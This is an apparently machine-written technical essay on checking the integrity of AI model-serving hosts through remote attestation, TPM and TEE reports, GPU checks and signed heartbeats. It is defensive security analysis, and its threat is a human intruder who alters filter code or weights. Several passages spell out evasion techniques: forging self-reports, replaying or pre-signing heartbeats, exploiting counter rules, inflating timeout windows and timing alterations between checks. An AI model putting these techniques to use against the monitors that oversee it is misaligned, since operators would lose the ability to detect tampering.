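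An inference engine can't restart for every request because it would have to load the weights each time, but a small filter can. Launching a program took about 120 microseconds on the test machine. Each host in the fleet of 1,000 answers two requests a second, so starting a new filter process for each request would take each host about a quarter of a millisecond per second. IMA would also check the filter's file at each launch. A filter that is itself a model would be too slow to start this way.

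### The argument for checking only at start-up

This repeated work is unnecessary if a measurement taken at start-up stays accurate. In a 2026 post about running AI models inside TEEs, NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". NVIDIA's service compares signed evidence from the GPU and the main processor with a manifest of known-good values. If everything matches, the host can receive secrets such as the key that decrypts the model. Attestation then adds no delay to individual requests.

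The argument that this is enough has three premises:

1. The software image is read-only, so its files cannot change after the measurement.
2. No new code can load after start-up.
3. Nothing can corrupt the code and data already in memory.

If all three premises are true, the software running today is the software that passed the check, and measuring it again would add no information. Spina and colleagues reject this conclusion. They write that a workload that passes at start-up may later load unauthorised code, acquire a kernel rootkit or begin sending data out, and that a start-up check would detect none of these. They don't say how often this happens, so the dispute depends on whether an operator can make the premises true.

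The operator can make most of the image read-only by putting the engine, libraries and Python files on storage that the host cannot write to. But the host still needs writable storage for logs, adapters that customers upload, and GPU code that the engine compiles and saves. This means some of the server's executable code will be on writable storage unless the operator compiles all the GPU code in advance.

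### Code that arrives after start-up

AI serving software routinely loads new code. Python programs often import a module only when a request first needs it, and engines accept plug-ins that add support for a new model or file format. If the engine loads a compiled plug-in a week after start-up, IMA adds an entry to its log, and the verifier can compare that entry with the baseline at the next check.

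Python files are harder to measure because the machine executes the Python interpreter, which then reads the script. A policy that measures only executed files therefore records the interpreter but not the script. Measuring everything the serving account reads would include the scripts, but also customers' uploads and other data that have no approved value. IMA's rules can select files by owner or security label, so the operator can give the Python files their own label and measure them without measuring the other data. Recent Linux kernels also provide a check that an interpreter can call before it runs a script, but each interpreter's developers have to add the call.

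Some code never exists as a file, so IMA may miss it. A Python program can assemble new code from text in memory, and an engine can generate GPU code to suit a particular request (just-in-time compilation). As with GPU code compiled at first start, the operator can monitor the program's behaviour and compile what it can in advance, though this somewhat reduces flexibility.

Engines may also choose between approved pieces of GPU code while they run. According to NVIDIA's post, FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, times several versions of a routine and selects the fastest for each input size. Two unaltered hosts could therefore use different code for the same question. The baseline has to include every version the library might choose, and a difference between two hosts alone is not suspicious.

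The premise that no new code loads is thus false for most AI servers, but recording at load time repairs much of the damage.

### Corruption in memory

Such a record assumes that memory stays intact, which neither the record nor a TEE can guarantee. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux inside a TEE is just as vulnerable to malicious inputs and rootkits as Linux on an ordinary machine. A serving host constantly processes untrusted text, and its operator can fix known flaws, such as those in Triton, but cannot show that none remain.

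Thomas and colleagues settle the dispute fairly well by distinguishing a long-lived service that handles untrusted inputs, which needs a second measurement, from a process that handles one input and exits, which doesn't. A host that starts, processes a batch of the operator's own documents for ten minutes and shuts down could reasonably rely on its start-up check, but a public chatbot's host that runs for a month would need to be measured again.

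Even repeated checks would miss most attacks that change only data. The operator could check the value that switches the filter on, but a serving process contains millions of other values, and most of them change legitimately with every request.

### GPU programs and GPU memory

The checks described so far run on the main processor. IMA can hash a file of GPU code as the engine reads it, but the driver then copies the code into the GPU's memory, which neither IMA nor LKIM measures.

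The attestation that GPU makers offered in 2026 doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't cover the programs a GPU is running or the weights in its memory. Spina and colleagues list the contents of a GPU's signed report as its model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its confidential computing mode is on, which is enough to expose an outdated driver. A server with eight GPUs has to produce eight reports. The draft mentions GPU memory access patterns as possible further evidence, though this depends on what each vendor provides and no standard exists yet.

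In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) tried to check GPU code without special hardware in the GPU. Their verifier runs inside an Intel SGX enclave on the same machine and sends the GPU a random challenge. A small program on the GPU uses the challenge to calculate a checksum over its own code and returns the result. This program occupies all the GPU's processing units and is as fast as the designers could make it, so an intruder who alters it must either get the checksum wrong or take longer. Once the checksum passes, the program hashes the GPU code the user wants to run and launches it.

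On an NVIDIA A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964. When they added a single instruction that does nothing, the shortest time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just above the limit. The margin is so small that a GPU running half a percent slower than expected would fail the test without any tampering, and the method assumes that the verifier knows the exact clock speed.

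SAGE would also suit an inference engine poorly. The check describes the GPU code just before launch, and the user has to repeat it for each new GPU program, but an engine runs many such programs for every token. On the Intel machine, the verifier took 102 seconds to calculate the correct checksum for itself, which is too slow for a check every minute. Ivanov and colleagues also trust the GPU driver and the library that communicates with it, both of which an intruder with administrator rights might replace. Their experiment shows that timing can reveal altered GPU code under controlled conditions, but they tested it on a program that multiplied matrices, not on a busy server running a language model.

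### The cost of hashing weights

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 140 gigabytes. At the same assumed speed of two gigabytes a second, hashing them once takes 70 seconds. Spina and colleagues recommend collecting run-time evidence every 60 seconds by default, so each pass would still be running when the next was due. Eight processor cores hashing separate parts could finish in about nine seconds if memory could supply the data fast enough, but they would have to repeat this every minute while the server also handled customer requests.

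The host could instead hash a one-gigabyte block of the weights at each heartbeat, in rotation, which takes half a second. It would cover all the weights in 140 heartbeats, or 140 minutes. A change to one block would go undetected for 70 minutes on average and 140 at most.

A small alteration can do a lot of harm in that time. The rank-one edit that Stojaczyk and Tinoco used changes one table of numbers. In this model, such a table could plausibly have 8,192 by 28,672 entries and occupy 0.47 gigabytes, so the whole edit could fit inside one of the 140 blocks.

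A fixed rotation is also predictable, so an intruder could restore a block shortly before its turn. The verifier can prevent this by choosing a block at random each time, but some blocks will then wait much longer. The chance that 140 random choices all miss a particular block is (139/140)^140, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of checking it, the verifier needs 418 heartbeats, which take almost seven hours. If the verifier instead has two blocks hashed each time, one in rotation and one at random, it still detects a lasting alteration within 140 minutes, and it may also catch an intruder who restores blocks only for their scheduled turns.

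These calculations are for a host that hashes the copy of the weights the model is using. Hashing the file on disk again would be easier, but it would not detect edits in GPU memory. The host has to either move the weights back to the main processor or hash them on the GPU. Moving them competes with ordinary work, and NVIDIA's post says that its confidential mode reduces bandwidth between the processor and GPU because the data travels encrypted. Hashing them on the GPU avoids the transfer but relies on a GPU program that an intruder could alter, which is the problem SAGE tried to solve. Engines may also split the weights between several GPUs or convert them to a more compact format, so the baseline needs hashes of the weights as the GPU stores them. Asking the model test questions with known answers avoids reading the memory, but it checks the model's behaviour rather than its weights.

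### Authenticated encryption

The authenticated encryption that MITRE's draft recommends avoids the delay at start-up, but it verifies the weights only at the moment of decryption.

Once the model is loaded, its weights are ordinary numbers in memory. The check value applies to the encrypted file, and the host does not need to recalculate it until it next loads the model. Even inside a TEE, any program with permission to write to that memory can change the weights.

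Spina and colleagues want the host to record the digest from decryption as attestation evidence. If a host loads its weights on 1 March and repeats that digest in every heartbeat, the heartbeat on 20 March still describes the weights as they were on 1 March. An intruder who edits the weights in GPU memory on 3 March changes neither the digest nor the encrypted file. When the host restarts, it decrypts the genuine weights again and the check passes, but restarting also erases the altered copy and the evidence of tampering with it.

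## Why a server cannot vouch for itself

In all the measurements described so far, a program on the serving host hashes the filter library or reads the kernel's tables, then sends the result to the verifier. An intruder with full control of the host also controls that program. After replacing the library, the intruder can make the program send the genuine library's hash, which every earlier report contained. The verifier then receives the same message from the altered host as from the other 999.

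A host's report that it matches the baseline is evidence that it is unaltered only if an altered host is less likely to send that report. Suppose one host in 1,000 is altered and every unaltered host reports a match. If the intruder can always forge a match, a host that reports one still has a one-in-1,000 chance of being altered, so the verifier has learned nothing. If intruders succeed in forging a match only one time in ten, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. Self-reports can therefore help detect a careless or weak intruder, but not one with full control of the host.

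The argument rests on three claims: software on the host produces the report, whoever controls that software controls the report, and the intruder controls the software. Each defence tries to make one of these claims false.

### Fresh questions and time limits

A nonce proves that the host replied after the verifier asked, but the intruder's program can copy the nonce into a false report. The verifier could instead ask for a hash of the nonce joined with the filter library. Nobody can calculate that hash in advance, but an intruder who keeps a copy of the genuine library can hash the copy when asked.

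Older research on timing-based software attestation tried to detect this trick by the extra time it takes. SAGE, the experiment with GPU code, is a recent example, and its timing margin was tiny even with the verifier on the same machine. Response times over a network can easily vary by more than that, and an intruder could pass the calculation to a faster computer. Citing papers from 2009 and 2012, Thomas and colleagues write that reliable attestation without hardware support "seems hopeless" because a dishonest operating system could send the same evidence as an honest one.

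### Moving the measuring software out of reach

An operator can have a separate monitoring agent, a program with its own account on the host, take the measurements. This works against an intruder who has taken over only the serving process, but an intruder with administrator rights can usually stop the agent, replace it or change what it sends.

Linux can restrict even an administrator. Thomas and colleagues used SELinux, a part of the kernel that enforces fixed rules about which programs may access which files, to stop the administrator account from modifying their measuring programs. They also set IMA to block altered copies from running. Both protections are part of the kernel, so they fail if the intruder corrupts it, as the team's tests with IMA showed.

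The measuring software can also run beneath the kernel, with the hypervisor, which runs a machine's virtual machines and keeps them apart. Older versions of LKIM used this arrangement, and even a sophisticated rootkit in the measured kernel could not falsify the data LKIM received. But the cloud provider controls the hypervisor on rented machines, and an intruder who enters through the BMC or a DPU may be able to tamper with it.

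Each time the measurement moves to a lower layer, fewer people could forge a report. But nothing measures the lowest layer, however many layers of software the operator adds. The verifier therefore has to accept some component without measuring it, called the root of trust. This is usually hardware, because an intruder with only software access cannot rewrite a chip's circuits or read a key that never leaves the chip.

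### The TPM's extend rule

With a TPM, the host's software no longer produces the whole report. The TPM stores measurements in registers, which in this example start at zero when the machine powers on. Software can change them only by extending, the calculation that also protects IMA's log:

new value = hash(old value joined with measurement)

On the machine that Thomas and colleagues built, register 4 receives two entries at start-up. The firmware hashes a small program called the shim and extends the register with the result, s. The shim then hashes the boot loader, the program that starts the kernel, and extends the register with the result, g:

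- R0 = 0
- R1 = hash(R0 joined with s)
- R2 = hash(R1 joined with g)

The verifier has the approved values of s and g, so it can calculate R2 for itself.

Suppose an intruder has replaced the boot loader with one whose hash is g\*. The shim measures the boot loader before starting it, so the register already contains hash(R1 joined with g\*) when the intruder's code first runs. That code cannot delete the entry or set the register to R2. It can only extend the register again, and to reach R2 it would need a measurement x for which hash(current value joined with x) equals R2. With SHA-256, the best known way to find x is to guess, which would take about 2^256 (10^77) attempts. Adding the genuine g doesn't work either, because the register would then summarise three entries instead of two. Restarting the machine sets the register back to zero, but the shim then measures the altered boot loader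 again.

The TPM records whatever values software sends it and never inspects the disk or memory. The first entry is therefore only as reliable as the firmware that makes it, and Thomas and colleagues treat that firmware as a second root of trust. After start-up, a corrupted kernel can load the altered filter library and extend the register with the genuine library's hash. The extend rule protects entries made before an intruder took control but doesn't ensure that later ones are accurate.

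### What a TPM report proves

The verifier requests a signed TPM report by sending a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with the values of the chosen registers. The verifier checks that the signature comes from the TPM it has on record for this host, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the register values match the baseline.

Thomas and colleagues restrict the signing key so that the TPM will use it only while registers 4, 7, 8, 9 and 11 contain the values that an approved start-up produces. Any valid signature then shows that the machine started correctly. The team altered each start-up component in turn, and each time the changed register values made the key unavailable. However, every approved change to those components requires a new key or a newly signed policy for the old one.

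An intruder who can't steal the key may still be able to use it. The TPM can't identify which program sent a signing request, so the prototype also requires a secret that only the proper signing program should be able to read. An intruder who corrupted the kernel even briefly could copy that secret, repair the kernel, and request signatures later. Thomas and colleagues call the secret a stopgap and recommend changes to Linux that would let the TPM accept requests only from a designated program.

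### What a TEE report proves

AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine (VM), produces a different kind of report. When the VM launches, a security processor inside the main chip records a digest of the VM's configuration, memory layout and initial memory contents, then signs that digest on request. Spina and colleagues also expect such a report to give the firmware version and confirm that debugging is off. The verifier no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the long sequence of start-up programs beneath the VM.

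The report also contains a field that the virtual machine fills in itself, often with a nonce or the fingerprint of a public key. The security processor signs this field without checking whether its contents are true. A serving host could use the field to report the latest hash of its filter library. Unlike the launch digest, which is hardware evidence, that hash would be a self-report from a kernel that an intruder may have corrupted since launch.

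SEV-SNP could also help, because it can divide a virtual machine's memory into up to four privilege levels. Thomas and colleagues have sketched, but not built, a design in which LKIM can read the kernel's memory and the kernel cannot access LKIM's.

The same problem affects the software that compares measurements with the baseline. Spina and colleagues want to run it inside the TEE, or at the TEE's edge, and send out only a signed verdict. This keeps the raw measurements private and avoids transmitting gigabytes of kernel data every minute. They allow the software to run in a companion container inside the same TEE, but that container would normally share a kernel with the serving software, and a rootkit in that kernel could change the verdict before it was signed. Their other option, running the comparison at a higher privilege level, is safer. They also suggest measuring the comparison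 software's settings, since an intruder who changed those could obtain a genuine signature on a false pass.

### NVIDIA's separate GPU report

The main processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, so the GPU needs its own root of trust. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, and says the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. The GPU signs its hardware report with this key, and NVIDIA's attestation service checks that report alongside the main processor's.

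Because different companies certify the two keys, a pair of valid reports does not prove that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine. Spina and colleagues require the GPU's nonce to be calculated from the same inputs as the processor's, so the verifier can confirm both reports answer the same request. This stops a host from reusing an old GPU report, though a dishonest host might still forward the request to a GPU elsewhere.

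These reports attest to a confidential mode, which slows the server slightly. In NVIDIA's tests of its own hardware, turning the mode on reduced output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion parameters, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests.

### Measuring from the bottom up

None of these reports covers a running server completely, so Thomas and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence in a system they call layered attestation. Their rule is to measure each component before the components that depend on it. They applied it to the computer that screens emails between two networks, where each message passes through separate programs for intake, rewriting, filtering and export. The order is:

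1. At start-up, each program measures the next, from the firmware to the kernel. A script then measures the policies that control IMA and SELinux, and the TPM's registers store the results.
2. When the verifier requests a new round, IMA checks the program that coordinates the round, and then LKIM, before either starts.
3. LKIM measures the running kernel.
4. Other small programs, which IMA also checks as they start, hash the SELinux policy, the email system's configuration files and its executables.
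5. The TPM signs the collected results, which include the verifier's nonce.

The order of the checks matters because an intruder may repair a component just before it is checked. If the configuration files were checked first and the kernel last, a corrupted kernel could present genuine files for hashing, and the intruder could then restore the kernel before LKIM checked it. If the kernel were checked first, the intruder would have to corrupt it in the few seconds between that check and the check of the files.

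Thomas and colleagues assume a strong opponent who can log in as an administrator, restart the machine with software of their choice, send it any message, and corrupt the running kernel and quickly restore it. They also assume the opponent cannot alter the hardware or start-up firmware, time a quick corruption around the measurements, or exploit the known weaknesses of LKIM and IMA.

The team used a program to search for every sequence of corruptions and repairs that would end in a false pass. It found none when all these restrictions held, but the opponent can win if any one of them is removed, so an operator knows which assumptions to examine. For an AI serving host, the assumption about hardware and firmware is the most doubtful. Eclypsium demonstrated changing a server's memory through a DPU, a component this system doesn't measure, and an intruder in the BMC might replace the firmware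 that makes the first measurement.

The practical tests covered fewer attacks than the search. The team replaced each of the email programs with a malicious version, and each replacement was detected. The team did not try to replay an old report or forge a new one, and relied on the nonce and the protected key to defeat both.

The measured slowdown was small. A round every 15 seconds reduced the number of emails processed by 1.3%, and a round every 60 seconds reduced it by 0.9%. Compiling the Linux kernel took 2.3% longer with 15-second rounds. The paper lists a 0.7% loss for a web server, but that figure matches its raw data for the 30-second run, and the raw data for 15 seconds show a 2.0% loss. All these tests used a program that imitates a TPM. A physical chip may sign more slowly, so the slowdown on a real server could be somewhat larger.

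### Whose signature the verifier accepts

A chip's signature is useful only if the verifier has reason to believe that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. That reason usually comes from a chain of certificates, in which each key's owner vouches for the next key, or from a service that checks the chip's report and signs a verdict. Spina and colleagues call the basis for this belief a trust anchor and distinguish three types.

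| Trust anchor | How the verifier checks the report | What the verifier has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon only (Type A) | It follows the certificates from the chip's key to the manufacturer's published root key | The manufacturer certifies only genuine chips, and this chip's key is still secret |
| Cloud provider's service (Type B) | It accepts a verdict or credential from the cloud provider | The manufacturer's certificates are sound, and the provider's service is honest and free of intruders |
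| Hardware vendor's service (Type C) | It accepts a verdict signed by a service that the manufacturer runs | The manufacturer's certificates are sound, and it also runs an honest and secure online service |

Spina and colleagues say that no type is better than another in the abstract and that the choice depends on whom the verifier distrusts. By that standard, relying on the cloud provider's service makes little sense for an operator worried about the provider's own staff. The provider would be vouching for its own machines, which is the same problem as a server reporting on itself.

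A single server can use more than one type of evidence. Its main processor's report might lead straight to the manufacturer's root key, while its GPU's report passes through NVIDIA's service. Spina and colleagues expect end users to require silicon-only evidence by default, because these users did not choose the cloud provider. A hospital that followed this policy would have to reject a verdict from NVIDIA's service. The draft also allows the hospital to check the GPU's report against NVIDIA's certificates itself. It would still have to trust NVIDIA to have made the GPU properly, but an intruder in NVIDIA's online service could no longer give it a false verdict.

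### When signing keys leak

Every route in the table depends on the chip's signing key being secret. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues warn in *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, a set of slides on the same email system, that a stolen attestation key invalidates all the results and that such a long-lived key is difficult to protect. They were describing a key in a TPM, but the same is true of keys in TEEs, some of which researchers have now extracted.

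The best-known case is TEE.fail, the physical attack that Imamura cites. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that they extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server that Intel's own system rated as trusted. With that key they could sign false reports for machines with no TEE protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running work outside any TEE, using a GPU report from another computer. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. They spent far less than the roughly $170,000 that earlier work had estimated for such equipment. The Hacker News (2025) notes that two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, came a few weeks earlier and targeted an older type of memory.

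The manufacturers reply that their TEEs were never meant to stop someone with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) calls such attacks out of scope and says the company plans no mitigation. According to SC Media, Intel doesn't plan one either. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. MITRE's draft also excludes physical attacks and leaves them to the cloud provider's security staff.

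This reply is consistent with what the manufacturers had promised, and it is reasonable for a guarded data centre where few people can open a server. But it does not protect a verifier that accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, wherever it is. Someone who extracts a key from a server at home can use it to impersonate a server in that data centre.

Chuang and colleagues describe two responses that some TEE users have begun to adopt. One is to verify that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility. The other, which is stricter, is to list the individual processors known to be in safe places and refuse all others. An operator with 1,000 serving hosts could reasonably keep such a list, and a key stolen from a processor outside the fleet would then be useless to an attacker. The list would not help if someone working in the data centre stole the key from a listed machine.

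Physical security also does not stop an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with that secret could forge a report showing the latest firmware, so requiring a minimum version would not expose the forgery. A cautious verifier would have to refuse all reports from that generation of processors, even though most of the machines sending them would not have been tampered with.

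## What a heartbeat proves and what silence means

A signed report describes a serving host at only one moment, even when nobody has stolen the signing key. A heartbeat scheme collects a new report at every interval, so the verifier can withdraw trust soon after the software changes. A missing report is also evidence, but weaker, because it can have many innocent causes.

### Health checks and integrity heartbeats

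Most operators already check their servers every few seconds. The load balancer, the program that spreads users' requests across the servers, sends each server a short test message and stops sending it work if no reply comes. This health check shows that some process on the server accepted a connection and replied.

The host with the altered filter library passes every health check because its service works normally. To detect the alteration, an integrity heartbeat has to contain the result of a new measurement of the software. A signed "still running" message sent once a minute proves who sent it, but doesn't show whether the software has changed.

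| Event on the host | Health check | Integrity heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| The serving process crashes | No reply | May still arrive and report a match |
| The service loads an altered filter library | Normal reply | Mismatch |
| An intruder stops the measuring program | Normal reply | No heartbeat |
| The network connection fails | No reply | No heartbeat |

The operator needs both, since a heartbeat can report a perfect match from a host that no longer answers anyone.

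### One beat from start to finish

Suppose an intruder restarts the service on one host with the altered library at 12:00:20. The host sends a heartbeat every 60 seconds, the default that Spina and colleagues recommend. The next beat goes as follows:

1. At 12:01:00 a timer on the host starts a round of measurement. The verifier can also start a round at any other time by sending a challenge with a nonce in it.
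2. The measuring software collects the log of loaded files and checks the kernel. This takes about five seconds, as it did on the email computer that Thomas and colleagues tested.
3. The comparison software finds a hash that is not in the baseline and records a failure. In a simpler scheme than MITRE's, the verifier makes this comparison itself.
4. The software adds the host's identity, the time and the next number from a counter that rises by one with each beat.
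5. It signs all of this with a key that the verifier has already linked to the host.
6. A delivery service, which MITRE's draft calls the publisher, sends the signed message to the verifier.
7. The verifier checks the signature, the counter and the timestamp, reads the failure, and withdraws trust at 12:01:06.

The altered library ran for 46 seconds, during which the host answered about 92 questions. This assumes the intruder controlled neither the measuring software nor the signing key.

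### Which field stops which trick

Spina and colleagues use one signature to cover the host's identity, the verdict, the counter and the timestamp. A reply to a challenge also contains the nonce.

| Field | What the verifier checks | What the field prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Host identity | It names the host the verifier expects | Passing off a clean host's result as the altered host's |
| Counter | It is higher than the last number accepted | Replay and reordering |
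| Timestamp | It is recent, allowing for clock error | Late delivery of a beat the verifier has not seen before |
| Nonce | It equals the value just sent | A reply prepared in advance |
| Signature | It is valid under this host's key | Forgery, and changes to any other field |

An intruder on the network could record heartbeat 5,000, which reported a match, and send it again after altering the host. The verifier has already accepted number 5,000, so it rejects the copy. If the intruder holds back heartbeat 5,001 and delivers it an hour later, the number is acceptable, but the old timestamp reveals the delay.

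Sequence numbers and timestamps don't stop an intruder who briefly controls the signing program. The intruder could set the host's clock forward, sign 1,440 passing heartbeats with rising numbers and plausible times, and release one a minute for the next day. Only a nonce prevents this, because nobody can sign a random value before the verifier has chosen it. In MITRE's draft, the nonce is an optional part of status queries. A verifier that only listens for scheduled heartbeats would accept the pre-signed ones, so it should also send occasional challenges that contain a nonce.

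Under the draft's counter rule, the verifier rejects any beat whose number is not higher than the last one it received. An intruder can use this rule to hide an attack. Suppose beat 103 reports a corrupted kernel. The intruder delays it on the network, repairs the kernel, and lets through beat 104, which reports a pass. When beat 103 arrives, the verifier discards it as out of order, although it is the only evidence of the attack.

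A better rule is that a late beat can never restore trust, but a late beat that reports a failure still counts if its signature is valid. The verifier should also detect the jump from 102 to 104 and request the missing result. Otherwise an intruder who can drop a single beat has almost two minutes between the measurements before and after it.

### A new message with an old measurement

A nonce shows that the message is new, but the value inside could be much older. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023), a reference design from the body that writes internet standards, deals with this by adding two periods together:

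age of the value = (time of the verifier's check − time it sent the nonce) + (time the host made the report − time it took the measurement)

The verifier can estimate a hash's age by adding the time between sending a nonce and checking the reply, measured on its own clock, to the time between hashing and reporting, measured on the host's clock. The two clocks don't have to agree because each measures only its own interval. Suppose the verifier sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and checks the reply at 12:00:05. If the host reports that it hashed the filter library 55 minutes before making the report, the hash is about 55 minutes old, and a verifier with a one-minute limit should reject it. The host supplies the 55-minute figure and could falsify it, so this calculation catches only a host that openly reuses an old result.

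With timestamps, the verifier needs no nonce and can compare the host's time with its own. The limit then has to allow for the largest difference between the two clocks, and both machines need a secure way to set their clocks.

A third method replaces the host's clock with a shared signal. *Epoch Markers* (2026), an IETF draft standard, describes a dedicated system called the Epoch Bell that sends out "time ticks". Each machine enters a new period when it receives a tick, and hosts include the latest tick in their reports. In a fleet of 1,000 hosts, the verifier therefore doesn't have to send and remember 1,000 separate nonces.

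However, ticks give attackers a new target. As the IETF notes in its architecture, an attacker who stops ticks from reaching a host leaves it in a past period, and the verifier will usually reject its reports as stale. Delaying ticks is worse, because a verifier still in an earlier period can accept a report from that period as fresh even though an intruder has since taken over the host. Transport that detects missing or reordered messages doesn't prevent this, because the delayed ticks arrive complete and in order.

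### After a reboot

A reboot sets the counter back to its starting value, so the verifier can't continue from the last number it saw. Spina and colleagues treat every reboot, crash recovery or restart of the TEE as a new session. The verifier discards all trust from the old session, and the host must complete a full attestation to be trusted again. Without this rule, an intruder could restart a trusted host with altered software, and the verifier would still trust it.

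The four signed fields in the draft don't include a session number, which leaves a small gap. Suppose the publisher runs on another machine and keeps the same key while the host restarts. A recorded pass with number 5,000 from the old session then has a valid signature and a higher number than anything in the new one. Only its timestamp would show the verifier that it is old. Signing a random session number with the other fields would close the gap.

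Restarts also cause false alarms, because a large GPU server can take several minutes to start and sends no heartbeats during that time. To avoid this, the operator can tell the verifier about a planned restart beforehand. An intruder who abuses this notice gains little, because the host still has to pass a full attestation before it serves anyone.

### Why silence has to count as a warning

An intruder who alters a host has four options for the next heartbeat. Sending it unmodified triggers an alarm, modifying it invalidates the signature, and replaying an old one fails the counter check. The fourth option is to send no heartbeat.

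MITRE's *Threat Model* (2026) acknowledges that cryptography cannot force a compromised publisher to send news of a breach, and that whoever controls the underlying machine can always drop its network traffic or shut it down. If the verifier ignored missing heartbeats, an intruder could defeat the rest of the scheme by unplugging the host. The verifier therefore has to withdraw trust from a host that stays silent for too long.

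The silence window is the longest silence a verifier allows. Spina and colleagues recommend twice the reporting interval, which gives 120 seconds with the default interval of 60. They also recommend that the publisher state the current interval in its messages, so that each verifier can adjust its limits. A cautious verifier would also cap the interval it accepts. Without a cap, an intruder could change the stated interval from 60 seconds to one hour and gain a silence window of two hours.

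### A dishonest publisher

The publisher may deliver results for many hosts, so compromising it could hide tampering on all of them. MITRE's draft uses two kinds of timer. The publisher runs one for each host and announces a failure if that host sends nothing within the window. The verifier runs another for the publisher and stops trusting the hosts if no signed message arrives in time.

The two delays can add up. Suppose a host falls silent just after sending a heartbeat. The publisher waits 120 seconds before announcing the failure, but an intruder disables the publisher just before it can do so. If the publisher had sent a routine message a moment earlier, the verifier waits another 120 seconds, so the host stays trusted for up to four minutes.

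MITRE lets the publisher reset the verifier's timer with a signed "keep-alive", a message that shows only that the publisher is still working. A dishonest publisher could send these indefinitely while leaving out one host's results. The verifier can detect this by keeping a separate timer for each host and resetting it only when that host's counter rises.

A dishonest publisher might also report a pass where the host reported a failure. Spina and colleagues answer that the publisher forwards material the TEE has signed and does not have the TEE's keys. But they also say the publisher signs each published event with its own key. A verifier that checked only the publisher's signature would accept a false pass, so it has to check the TEE's signature on the verdict as well.

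The last safeguard is a public log where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them. One example is Rekor, which software makers use to record their signatures. Spina and colleagues write that any discrepancy between the log and the publisher's messages would prove "publicly and irrefutably" that the publisher lied.

That claim is true if the publisher sends the verifier a pass for beat 103 and the log contains a signed failure with the same number. The claim is too strong if beat 103 is in the log but never reached the verifier, because an ordinary network fault would look the same. The log's entries also need to come from somewhere other than the publisher, because a publisher that writes the log can omit a failure from both the log and the beats it sends to the verifier.

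### Slow or stopped

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, considered networks in which a message can take any length of time to arrive. They traced several known impossibility results to the fact that nobody can determine whether a silent process has crashed or is only "very slow".

Suppose a verifier decides that a host has stopped after T seconds of silence. A working host whose next message takes slightly longer than T looks the same as a stopped one at that point, so the verifier will wrongly decide that it has stopped. Raising T only means that a message has to be slower to cause this mistake. A verifier that waits forever never makes the mistake, but it never detects a stopped host either.

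Chandra and Toueg describe a failure detector by two properties. Completeness means it eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and accuracy limits how often it suspects a working one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier can be complete by suspecting every host or perfectly accurate by suspecting none.

In their practical method, each process regularly sends "is-alive" messages. If a receiver suspects a process and then hears from it, the receiver drops the suspicion and lengthens its time limit for that process. On many real networks, this eventually stops the false suspicions.

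A tampering verifier that lengthens its timeout window after each false alarm should set a maximum. Otherwise, an intruder on the network could lengthen the window by repeatedly delaying beats until after the verifier raises an alarm. If the window starts at 150 seconds and grows by 30 after each false alarm, ten staged delays extend it to seven and a half minutes. The intruder can then alter the host and stop its beats for that long before the verifier reacts.

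Chandra and Toueg also mention Isis, an older system. When Isis wrongly suspected that a process had crashed, it forced the process to crash, so its suspicions always became correct. Similarly, an operator that replaces every silent host doesn't need to know whether the host was slow, stopped or altered, as long as it can tolerate occasionally replacing a working machine.

### How long an alteration lasts

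Suppose an intruder makes a lasting change at a random moment on a host that measures itself every 60 seconds. The next measurement starts 30 seconds later on average and 60 at most. If measurement, comparison and delivery take six seconds, the average exposure time is 36 seconds and the longest is 66.

The altered host answers about 72 questions in 36 seconds. With only a start-up check, it might run for 30 days and answer 5.2 million questions, about 5,200 of them with answers that the genuine filter would have blocked. Heartbeats greatly reduce the harm, but they can't undo what happens before trust is withdrawn. A library that copies prompts to an outside address will already have sent about 72 of them.

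An intruder who stops the heartbeats instead gets more time. The verifier waits 120 seconds after the last beat, and the intruder made the change during the first 60 of those seconds. The change therefore goes undetected for 60 to 120 seconds, or 90 on average.

A temporary change may fall between two checks. If the host checks its kernel at one random moment in each minute, a ten-second change within that minute has a one-in-six chance of being present at the check. If an intruder repeats the change once an hour for a day, there is a 98.7% chance that it is present during at least one check, since (5/6)^24 is 0.013. If the checks always start on the minute, the same intruder may avoid them all.

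Making the heartbeat irregular would interfere with the silence window, because with a beat at a random moment in each minute, the gap between two beats could approach 120 seconds even if none went missing. The operator can instead keep the regular beat and add challenges at random times. Spina and colleagues ask for on-demand attestation, which uses the same evidence and comparison as a scheduled round. They intend it for events such as an audit or a threat warning, but it would also work here, provided that the intruder's code can't see the challenge and repair the kernel before the measurement begins.

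### Lost beats and the silence window

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, replaced the question of whether a detector is ever wrong with three quantities that an operator can measure:

- Detection time is how long the detector takes to start suspecting a stopped process for good.
- Mistake recurrence time is the period from one false suspicion to the next.
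- Mistake duration is how long a false suspicion lasts.

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between how often a detector makes mistakes and how quickly it corrects them. Chen and colleagues describe two detectors that are both right 75% of the time, though one makes four times as many mistakes as the other. For a verifier that cuts off a host at each alarm, the number of mistakes matters more than how quickly the next heartbeat would have corrected them.

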